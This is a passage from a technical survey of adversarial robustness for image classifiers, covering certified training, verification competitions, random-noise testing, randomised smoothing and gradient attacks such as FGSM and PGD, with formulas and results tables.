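In practice, tighter bounds often make training worse, although they should reduce this disadvantage. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, 2021) trained the same network to classify handwritten digits with different bounds and measured the share of images they could certify at ε = 0.3. Training with intervals reached 86.8%. Training with the parallel-line bound reached 69.8%, although by their measure that bound was about four times as tight as intervals on an ordinarily trained network. Another method, which is provably tighter than intervals on every network, reached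 only 83.7%.

Jovanović and colleagues also proved that a perfect optimiser would never do worse with such a provably tighter bound, so the problem must be in how training searches for parameters. Some tight methods choose between two lines for an undecided unit, depending on whether its range extends further above or below zero. A tiny change in the weights can flip that choice and make the loss jump, and the jump can't be predicted from the slope of the loss. Other tight methods avoid jumps, but their losses depend on the weights in complicated ways. Interval losses have neither problem. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter methods to fix one problem, they often made another worse.

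A bound that is loose on ordinary networks may be tighter on a network trained with it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that training with interval bounds produces networks on which those bounds are fairly tight.

Recent methods mix the two sides of the inequality. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR uses an attack to choose a small box inside the ball and computes intervals only for that box. Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with a term that makes the network imitate an adversarially trained one. None of these mixtures is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low training loss alone no longer proves that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the network after training.

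For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the 2025 paper on orthogonal layers lists results for intervals and SABR, and Ladner and colleagues give results for two networks trained with MTL-IBP.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 57.19% | not listed | 35.49% |
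| MTL-IBP, wider network | 57.74% | not listed | 34.60% |

Clean accuracy differs by almost nine percentage points across these rows, while certified accuracy barely changes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the main methods under equal conditions and found that recent progress was much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger radii. Interval methods also don't have the best results at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this setting out of its comparison because networks with a built-in L have been the undisputed leaders there.

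These numbers are low because most of the test images are either misclassified to begin with or have a real adversarial example nearby, not because the verifier fails to reach an answer. For the interval-trained network, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by 0.1 percentage points, so almost no image is left in doubt. For the first MTL-IBP network, the verifier ran out of time on 134 of 10,000 test images. Even if all of those were robust, certified accuracy would rise only to about 36.8%. The most robust model on the public leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that accuracy is not certified.

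### What verification software can handle

In VNN-COMP, each program receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a time limit, and must either prove the required property or produce a counterexample. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven had entered by the July 2026 deadline. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in 2026. The table gives the best result by any program in 2026 on four of the benchmarks.

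| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Time per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

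The ACAS Xu row shows how much the field has progressed, because the original runs on those problems took from seconds to days and some never finished. The VGG-16 row is less impressive than it looks, because while some of its problems allow changes to all 150,528 input values, others allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer units undecided. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. To keep verification feasible, the vision transformer benchmark uses models cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, with a radius of only 1/255.

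Networks from certified training can still be hard to verify. One 2026 benchmark contains 60 problems from six such networks, selected to include many on which α,β-CROWN had previously needed over 100 seconds or had failed to finish within 1,000. The best program solved 38 of the 60. Verification is hardest for networks whose training gave up less clean accuracy to make it easier. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, one such network reached 85.37% clean accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of all test images.

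A certificate can also be wrong if the program that issues it has errors. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and another program had 94. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### How close attacks come to the exact answer

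Exact methods can also measure how much an attack misses. Marro and Lombardi attacked small networks, some trained normally and some adversarially, using about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran seven attacks and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then used an exact solver to compute r, the true distance to the decision boundary in ℓ∞. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

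With thorough settings, the pool of attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. On CIFAR-10, the error was below 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, for more than 98% of images. A straight line fitted to the estimated and true distances explained over 99% of the variation, so the estimates could be corrected.

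An attack that overestimates the distance to the decision boundary will miss the adversarial examples in a ball only if the boundary lies just inside the ball's edge. If the estimate were always 2% too high, the attack would wrongly clear an input only when the true distance was between about 0.98ε and ε. On these networks, a good set of attacks therefore wrongly clears very few balls, although it visits a negligible fraction of their points.

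The networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the normally trained ones classified at most 55.81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases where the solver could not establish the exact distance, on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10, and attacks may do worst on those cases. Adversarial training also does not run seven attacks on each image at every step. Some of the seven were weak, though. One only added uniform random noise, and removing it together with the one-step fast gradient method barely changed how well the pool of attacks predicted the exact distances.

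## What do random perturbations and noise augmentation achieve?

Random perturbations are the easiest way to test or train a model away from its original examples, because drawing one requires no gradient and no knowledge of the model. They are also weak attacks, and Marro and Lombardi could drop uniform noise from their pool of attacks with almost no effect. The geometry of high-dimensional balls explains most of this weakness and shows how large the noise must be to be useful.

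### Why noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often noise changes a model's answer when the decision boundary near x is flat. The boundary lies at distance r from x, and the noise is uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius s > r around x. The boundary cuts a cap off this ball, so the probability that the noise crosses the boundary is the cap's share of the ball's volume.

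To bound that share, let c be the point on the boundary nearest to x. Take any point in the cap, and say that it lies a distance t from x in the direction of c and a distance u sideways. Then t is at least r, and t² + u² is at most s². The squared distance from c to this point is

$$(t-r)^2+u^2 \;\le\; s^2+r^2-2tr \;\le\; s^2-r^2$$

so the whole cap fits inside half of a ball of radius √(s² − r²) around c. Volume grows as the radius to the power d, which gives

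$$P(\text{noise crosses the boundary}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{s^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

On CIFAR-10 the exponent is 1,536, so the bound on the probability of crossing the boundary is about 10⁻¹⁹² for noise with s = 2r, 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for s = 5r and 10⁻⁷ for s = 10r. In three dimensions, noise with s = 2r crosses the boundary 16% of the time, so twenty draws would very probably include at least one crossing.

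The difference exists because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. A direction is a vector of length 1, so the squares of its d components add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The component towards the boundary is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. At d = 3,072 this is 1/55, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. Nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the noise has a length close to s, but it moves the input only about s/55 towards or away from the boundary. Crossings become common, at around 16% of draws, only when the noise is 55 times as long as r.

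Noise in an ℓ∞ ball behaves similarly. The score of the linear classifier with 3,072 weights, each now exactly 0.01 in size, can fall by 0.96 within a radius of 8/255. A random perturbation typically changes the score by only about 0.01, because its terms mostly cancel. For an input with a score of 0.9, the chance of drawing an adversarial example is below 10⁻⁵⁸¹ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms. The ball could still contain an enormous number of adversarial examples, since it holds about 10³⁷⁸⁰ storable images.

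Sutton and colleagues (2024, published version) show that, even in a very simple setting, a classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise but still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In their example, two classes are drawn uniformly from two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary is flat and halfway between them. In 10,000 dimensions, their bounds imply that the classifier is wrong on fewer than two points in a million. All but two in a million are also within 0.1 of the boundary, so an attacker can change the classification of nearly all points with a perturbation of that length. Random noise drawn from a ball of radius 0.1 causes an error at most about three times in 100,000.

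High dimension alone does not cause this effect. Sutton and colleagues also consider two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with no gap between the classes. As d grows, a typical point's distance to the boundary shrinks at the rate 1/√d, and the noise's movement towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the chance of a crossing stays above a fixed positive value however large d becomes. Noise misses adversarial examples when r is large compared with s/√d, so a modest gap between the data and the boundary is enough for random testing to miss them.

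### What 2,000 random draws find

Sutton and colleagues tested this on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 evenly spaced step lengths along it, up to an ℓ2 length of 5. They recorded the shortest step that changed the network's answer. On the median task, this attack changed the answer for 92% of the training images.

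They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each broken image, drawn from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. They counted an image as hit if any of the 2,000 changed the answer. The table compares the median hit rates with the maximum the flat-boundary formula allows for 2,000 draws, assuming the attack's length equals r.

| Noise radius | Limit for a flat boundary | Training images hit | Test images hit |
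|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × attack length | 10⁻¹⁸⁷% | 0.02% | 0.17% |
| 5 × attack length | 6 × 10⁻²³% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 10 × attack length | 0.02% | 41.19% | 40.57% |

Thus, 2,000 draws of noise five times as long as the attack failed to break about 97% of the images that a single gradient had broken. On ImageNet, where d = 150,528, Sutton and colleagues tested two standard pretrained networks. The gradient attack broke 94.2% of correctly classified images on one and 97.07% on the other. Noise ten times as long broke only 2.5% and 1.4% of those, and shorter noise broke almost none. The lower rates are consistent with the larger input dimension, although the networks and the number of classes also differ.

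The experiments support the claim that noise is a poor detector, but they do not confirm the formula. Every hit rate in the table exceeds the formula's limit for a flat boundary, and even the 0.02% in the first row exceeds it by more than 180 orders of magnitude. The gap is larger still for ImageNet, where the limit is below 10⁻³²⁰.

One likely reason is that the attack overestimates r. It follows a single direction chosen at x, so its length is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A modest error would be enough to explain the hits at ten times the attack length. If the true distance were about 62% of the estimate for every image, the flat model would predict hits on roughly 41% of images. The hits at five times the attack length require larger errors on a few images, with the boundary at less than a third of the estimated distance.

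Two results support this explanation. In some tasks, noise of the same length as the attack or shorter changed the answer on up to 0.26% of the images tested, so the attack had not found the nearest error for those images. For a photograph of a cat, the attack had length 1.94, and noise ten times as long caused errors in 83 of 2,000 draws. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would place it only about 0.6 from the photograph.

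A curved boundary could also produce the extra hits. Suppose the model answers correctly inside a ball of radius 50r, and x lies r inside its surface. The boundary is almost flat near x, but a sideways step of length 10r ends √(49² + 10²)·r, or 50.01r, from the centre, just outside the ball. About half of all random perturbations of that length would then cause an error, compared with one in ten million for a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues extend their result to boundaries that bend away from a plane, but the probability stays exponentially small only if the boundary's slope is below about r/s, which is 0.1 when the noise length s is 10r.

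The noise is also so strong at this scale that the boundary near the original image may matter little. For the cat image, it changed single pixel values by up to 1.83, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The experiment cannot separate this effect from errors in the estimate of r, but exact distances, like those Marro and Lombardi computed for small networks, could.

Finding no errors in random testing is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. If 2,000 random draws from the ball produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that errors fill less than about 0.15% of its volume. With a flat decision boundary at d = 3,072, an adversarial example could still lie only 5% of the ball's radius from its center.

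### Errors in long noise predict nearby errors

Noise is much more informative when it is long enough to cause some errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed change to each number in the input. If each change has standard deviation σ, the total length of the noise is close to σ√d.

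For a flat boundary, only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is then μ = Φ(−r/σ), so

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the decision boundary is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 5.54, or 24 times that distance. This agrees with the results of Sutton and colleagues, whose noise was at most ten times as long as the attack and therefore rarely reached the boundary.

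Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran a gradient attack to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. They argue that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rates in noise would lead us to expect, and that no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

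The formula can still be far off for a single image. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The formula therefore predicts a miniature poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original image. A gradient attack found one at 0.189, and it also found an error of another class at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any model. Among all error regions that contain a given share μ of an image's copies with Gaussian noise, a half-space has the greatest median distance from the noisy copies. At least half of the noisy copies must therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the median distance to be 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a model could misclassify no more than about three noisy copies in ten million. The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image,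 which could be farther from the errors than its noisy copies are.

Testing a defence in noise is a useful quick check on whether it works. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that only made gradients uninformative and that stronger attacks had since broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check can be wrong, because the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

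### Training on noisy images

Noise augmentation adds a new random perturbation to a training image each time the model trains on it. Sutton and colleagues tried it on nine of their CIFAR-10 tasks, with uniform noise of three sizes. The table gives medians over the nine tasks, measured on test images without noise.

| Largest change to each value | Test accuracy | Correct images that the attack broke | Average attack length |
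|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 1.05 |

Noise drawn from ℓ2 balls of matching size gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues conclude that even large noise does not make the networks much less susceptible and greatly reduces their accuracy. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the measure of susceptibility is harder to interpret because it counts any successful perturbation up to an ℓ2 length of 5, ten times the usual radius on CIFAR-10. Moving a boundary from 0.3 to 0.6 away would matter greatly at a radius of 0.5 but would not change this measure.

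The average attack length is more relevant, and it does increase for the strongest noise. Sutton and colleagues suggest this may be partly an artefact. The less accurate networks probably misclassify the images that were easiest to attack, and those images then drop out of the average.

Other experiments are more favourable to noise. Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian noise augmentation moderately improved robustness to small worst-case perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary and approximated training on unlimited data. Restricting the attacker to the data manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also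 find the examples difficult.

A rough calculation suggests why noise helps and why the benefit is limited. Ford and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, so the network saw 200 noisy copies of each image. If it still misclassified 0.1% of an image's possible noisy copies, there would be only an 18% chance that the 200 included an error. For a flat boundary, an error rate of 0.1% puts the boundary about 3.1σ from the image. Noise training can therefore push the boundary out to roughly three standard deviations, after which errors become too rare to learn from. Pushing it to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 requires a σ of about 0.16, which gives the noise a length of about 9.

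A network can learn to handle random noise on its training images, but it does much worse on new images with the same noise. With σ = 0.15 on CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues' network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images. An ordinarily trained network classifies 95% of clean test images correctly. Adversarial training also works less well on new images, so replacing worst-case points with random ones does not remove the problem.

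Training with noise also improves robustness mainly to noise. On ImageNet, it raised a network's accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy on images with artificial fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, propose choosing a different noise radius for each example. They draw points uniformly from a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest training example of another class, so balls with different labels never overlap. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these points still becomes accurate with enough data. The number of examples they prove sufficient contains the factor 3ᵈ·d^(d/2), which is about 10⁶⁸²² on CIFAR-10. Real tasks may need far fewer, but the guarantee is of no practical use at that dimension. It also concerns only ordinary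 accuracy, so it doesn't show that the augmentation produces robustness.

### Randomised smoothing certifies a vote

Noise can also support a proof about every point in a ball, but the proof applies to a different classifier from the one that receives the noise. Randomised smoothing starts with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds Gaussian noise many times, and answers with the class that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the correct class on a share p of noisy copies of x, with p above one half, then g is correct everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

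$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof looks for the least favourable f. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the centre of the noise by δ. Of all the classifiers that are correct on a share p of the noise around x, the one that loses the most from this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it is correct on a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

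which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Every other f does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumption about how f works or how large it is. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and f is correct on 99% of noisy copies, then R = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The certificate guarantees the majority vote across the entire ℓ2 ball of that radius, including at points nobody sampled. The base classifier f may still have an adversarial example very close to x, but it gives too few wrong answers on noisy copies to change the vote.

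Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with a 0.1% chance of error. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics processor of the time. Even if f is correct on all 100,000 copies, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Ordinary predictions are much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. But with that few copies, g gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close, and an attacker can try to force such cases.

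Sutton and colleagues argue that methods like this need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, because noise rarely produces an input that changes the answer. This objection is sound when noise is used to search for adversarial examples of f, but it does not apply to the certificate for g, which only requires an estimate of p. That estimate rises when f classifies all the noisy copies correctly, and the number of copies needed for a given accuracy does not depend on d.

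A certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius as the dimension d grows. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre, so the ball fits inside the certified region only if ε is at most R/√d. On CIFAR-10, R = 1.16 covers an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.35/255, short of the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, the same R covers about 0.76/255, less than one level of pixel brightness.

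Larger images can offset some of this penalty because they tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each four by four block of pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and cuts the noise in each pixel to a quarter. If σ can be four times as large at the higher resolution, R and √d both grow by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius R/√d stays constant. This works only if the extra pixels mostly repeat information that the smaller image already contains.

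Noise large enough to give a useful radius also hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier f on images with the same noise, so that its training data would include such inputs. In their ImageNet results, accuracy fell as the noise increased.

| Best σ | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius that fits inside | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 67% | 49% |
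| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 44% | 12% |

These were the first strong certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, which exact solvers could not handle. But the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside even the largest ℓ2 ball in the table has less than half the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several later extensions of smoothing. One uses adversarial training to improve f while still relying on the vote for the proof, and it gave the largest certified ℓ2 radii of its time. Another uses noise of different sizes in different directions to certify regions that are not round. The review also notes a series of negative results about smoothing.

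### Being correct on most of the ball

Some applications may not need a correct answer at every point in the ball. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose training a model to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. To state such a goal, we choose a distribution of perturbations, such as uniform noise in the ball, and a tolerance q. The model is robust at x if

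$$P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\ne y\big)\le q$$

A tolerance q of zero is practically the worst-case goal, and a larger q lets the model fail on a small part of the ball.

This differs from training to reduce the average loss under noise, because a model can have a low average loss over all images while failing on a large share of the ball around a few of them. Robey and colleagues train with a loss that gives extra weight to the perturbations of each image that the model handles worst. They report a better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, with considerably less computation than adversarial training. They also show in theory that the relaxed goal can avoid some of the lost accuracy and extra data that the worst-case goal entails.

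In high dimensions, requiring a model to be correct on most perturbations is much weaker than requiring it to be correct on all of them. With d = 3,072 and uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, tolerating errors on 1% of the noise allows a flat decision boundary about ε/24 from the data point. Even a tolerance of one in a million allows an adversarial example at a tenth of the radius. A gradient attack would easily find an adversarial example in either case. Lowering the tolerance further helps only slowly, and training needs more and more noise samples to check whether the model meets it.

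Noise augmentation aims for a low error rate on randomly perturbed inputs, which is enough when perturbations arise by chance and their distribution is roughly known. If a camera adds random sensor noise, an error on one photograph in a million may be acceptable, even if someone could construct that photograph deliberately. A low error rate is not enough when an attacker can choose the perturbation, because the attacker needs only one failure and can search for it. Noise augmentation also offers little protection if the real disturbances, such as fog, differ from the assumed noise.

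Handling most perturbations correctly comes closer to handling all of them when only a few numbers describe each perturbation. Two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical, describe a shift of a photograph, so a few thousand random shifts cover the possible shifts densely, and any region of errors they all miss must be small in both directions. When 3,072 pixel values change independently, errors can occupy a negligible share of the ball of allowed perturbations and still lie very close to the original image at its centre.

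## Why can a few gradient steps replace the search, and when do they miss?

Random noise is a weak attack because nearly all of its length goes in directions that barely affect the model. The gradient of the loss shows which directions affect the loss most, and it can be computed for all d input numbers at once. Gradient attacks can therefore find in a few steps adversarial examples that thousands of random draws miss, but they fail when the gradient at one point poorly predicts how the loss changes across the rest of the ball.

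### All the slopes in one backward pass

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list g of d slopes, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the input number xᵢ increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all the slopes together. It runs the model forward and stores each layer's output, then works backwards to the pixels, using the chain rule to turn the slopes for a layer's outputs into slopes for its inputs. The backward pass takes a small multiple of the forward pass's compute, and that multiple does not grow with d. Estimating the slopes by slightly changing one input number at a time would take 3,072 extra runs of the model for a CIFAR-10 image.

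For a small perturbation, the loss is close to linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta$$

Within the ℓ∞ ball, the right side is largest at the same corner as for a linear classifier:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how much the choice of point matters. They trained a network on handwritten digits with every pixel moved up or down by ε = 0.25 at random, so each training point was a random corner of the box. The network misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on the corners that FGSM selects.

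### Why several small steps find more than one large step

FGSM can miss an error by stepping past it. Suppose only one pixel can change, by up to 8 levels, and the margin of the correct class after a change of δ levels is |δ − 4| − 1. The margin is 3 at the original image and falls as δ increases, so FGSM moves to δ = 8. The margin there is 3 again, so the attack fails, even though the model is wrong at δ = 4, where the margin is −1. An attack that moves two levels at a time and recalculates the slope after each move reaches the error on its second step.

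Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats one update K times:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\big([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d\big), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_k + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big)$$

α is the step size, and Π projects any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. In ℓ∞, this clips each component of δ to [−ε, ε]. Implementations also keep pixel values in their valid range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255.

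PGD can still miss an adversarial example. If the margin has a shallow dip that stays above zero and a deeper one elsewhere that falls below zero, a search that starts near the shallow dip may settle there. A different random start may lead to the deeper one.

### What the search costs

Each attack step and each weight update takes one forward and one backward pass, so training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this rule closely. On the same CIFAR-10 setup, one pass through the data took 13.1 seconds with a method that needs no separate attack pass, 25.4 seconds with one attack step (1.9 times as long) and 104.9 seconds with seven (8.0 times as long).

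Adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with ten attack steps per image and 100 epochs, takes 55 million forward and backward passes, while enumeration would take about 10³⁷⁸⁹ checks.

### Do different searches find equally bad points?

A search that visits so few points would be unreliable if its result depended heavily on where it started. Mądry and colleagues tested for this dependence by starting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and running each search until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

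The searches ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their directions from the image were nearly perpendicular. On the line between two of these end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the ball contains many separate maxima with similar loss, and finding any one of them is much easier than finding one particular point.

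Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima could exist. Even 100,000 random starts would probably miss a maximum that PGD reaches only when it starts in a tiny share of the ball.

Small differences in loss can also decide whether an image counts as robust. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy fell from 93.2% under one 40-step search per image to 89.3% under twenty 100-step searches. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, plain PGD usually comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy measured by the leaderboard's attacks, which require much more computation.

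Exact verification gives stronger evidence that training on a few points can protect the others. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with FGSM from a random start and one with 40-step PGD. They then checked both with an exact solver at radius 0.1, because the solver was too slow at 0.3. It proved 96.8% of test images robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Both networks had withstood PGD attacks on about 97.6% of images, so the attacks missed adversarial examples for at most about 1% of images.

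### When training on the worst point lowers the worst loss

Finding a bad point helps only if learning from it reduces the worst loss in the ball. Let φ(θ) be that worst loss for one example, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. Danskin's theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, which a ball is. It also requires the loss to be differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in both θ and δ. Under these conditions, the rate at which φ changes as the parameters move in a direction h is

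$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

where δ* ranges over all the worst perturbations. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that point. A small enough step against this gradient then reduces the worst loss in the whole ball.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that the gradient at any single worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss φ, even when several points tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample, showing that a step in that direction can raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate is.

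Training on one highest-loss point can raise the loss at another, as a model with two parameters, a and b, shows. Suppose a = b = 0 and two points in the ball share the highest loss. The first has loss 1 + a and the second has loss 1 − 2a + b. Training on the first point alone lowers a. If a falls to −0.1, the first loss falls to 0.9 but the second rises to 1.2. Lowering b to −0.3 as well would have brought both losses to 0.9, but the first loss does not depend on b, so its gradient leaves b unchanged. The proof of the corollary showed that φ rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

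Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but near-ties may be common, since the restart experiment found many separate maxima of similar height. A training step of ordinary size could lower one maximum and raise another. The next search may find the new worst point, so training can still make progress over many updates.

Latorre and colleagues proposed choosing the update from several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth components and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. Ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

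PGD also returns only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the point found is the true maximum. Training then reduces the worst loss in that region, but not necessarily in the rest of the ball.

### Proofs for very wide networks

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, proved that adversarial training can reach any chosen low loss κ on its own attack if the network is wide enough. The network has two layers, ReLU units and random Gaussian starting weights, and training changes only the first layer. Inputs have length 1, the balls are ℓ2 balls of radius ρ, and any two of the n training examples are at least a distance D apart. The width required is a polynomial in

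$$d \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \text{where } \gamma \le D(D-2\rho)$$

An earlier analysis by Gao and colleagues required networks with width exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by constructing a function with one bump per training example. A low-degree polynomial keeps each bump close to the correct output throughout its ball and close to zero near the other examples. Zhang and colleagues show that a wide network can approximate this function without moving far from its starting weights, and that gradient descent does nearly as well as the best network close to those weights.

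The width depends strongly on how far apart the examples are. Suppose n = 50,000, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 (a typical upper limit for ρ, according to Zhang and colleagues). If D, the distance between the closest two examples, is about 1.22, as for random points in high dimensions, then (n/κ)^(1/γ) is about 14,000. If D is 0.3, it is about 10⁹⁵. The theorem removes the exponential dependence on d, but the network it requires could still be too wide to build.

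The loss in the theorem is the loss under whatever attack training uses, so it is the worst-case loss over the whole ball only if that attack finds the true maximum. The theorem would also hold for an "attack" that returned every image unchanged, but it would then apply only to clean training images. The proof therefore explains how training can succeed against its own attack, but not why a short PGD search should be good enough.

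### Free and fast adversarial training

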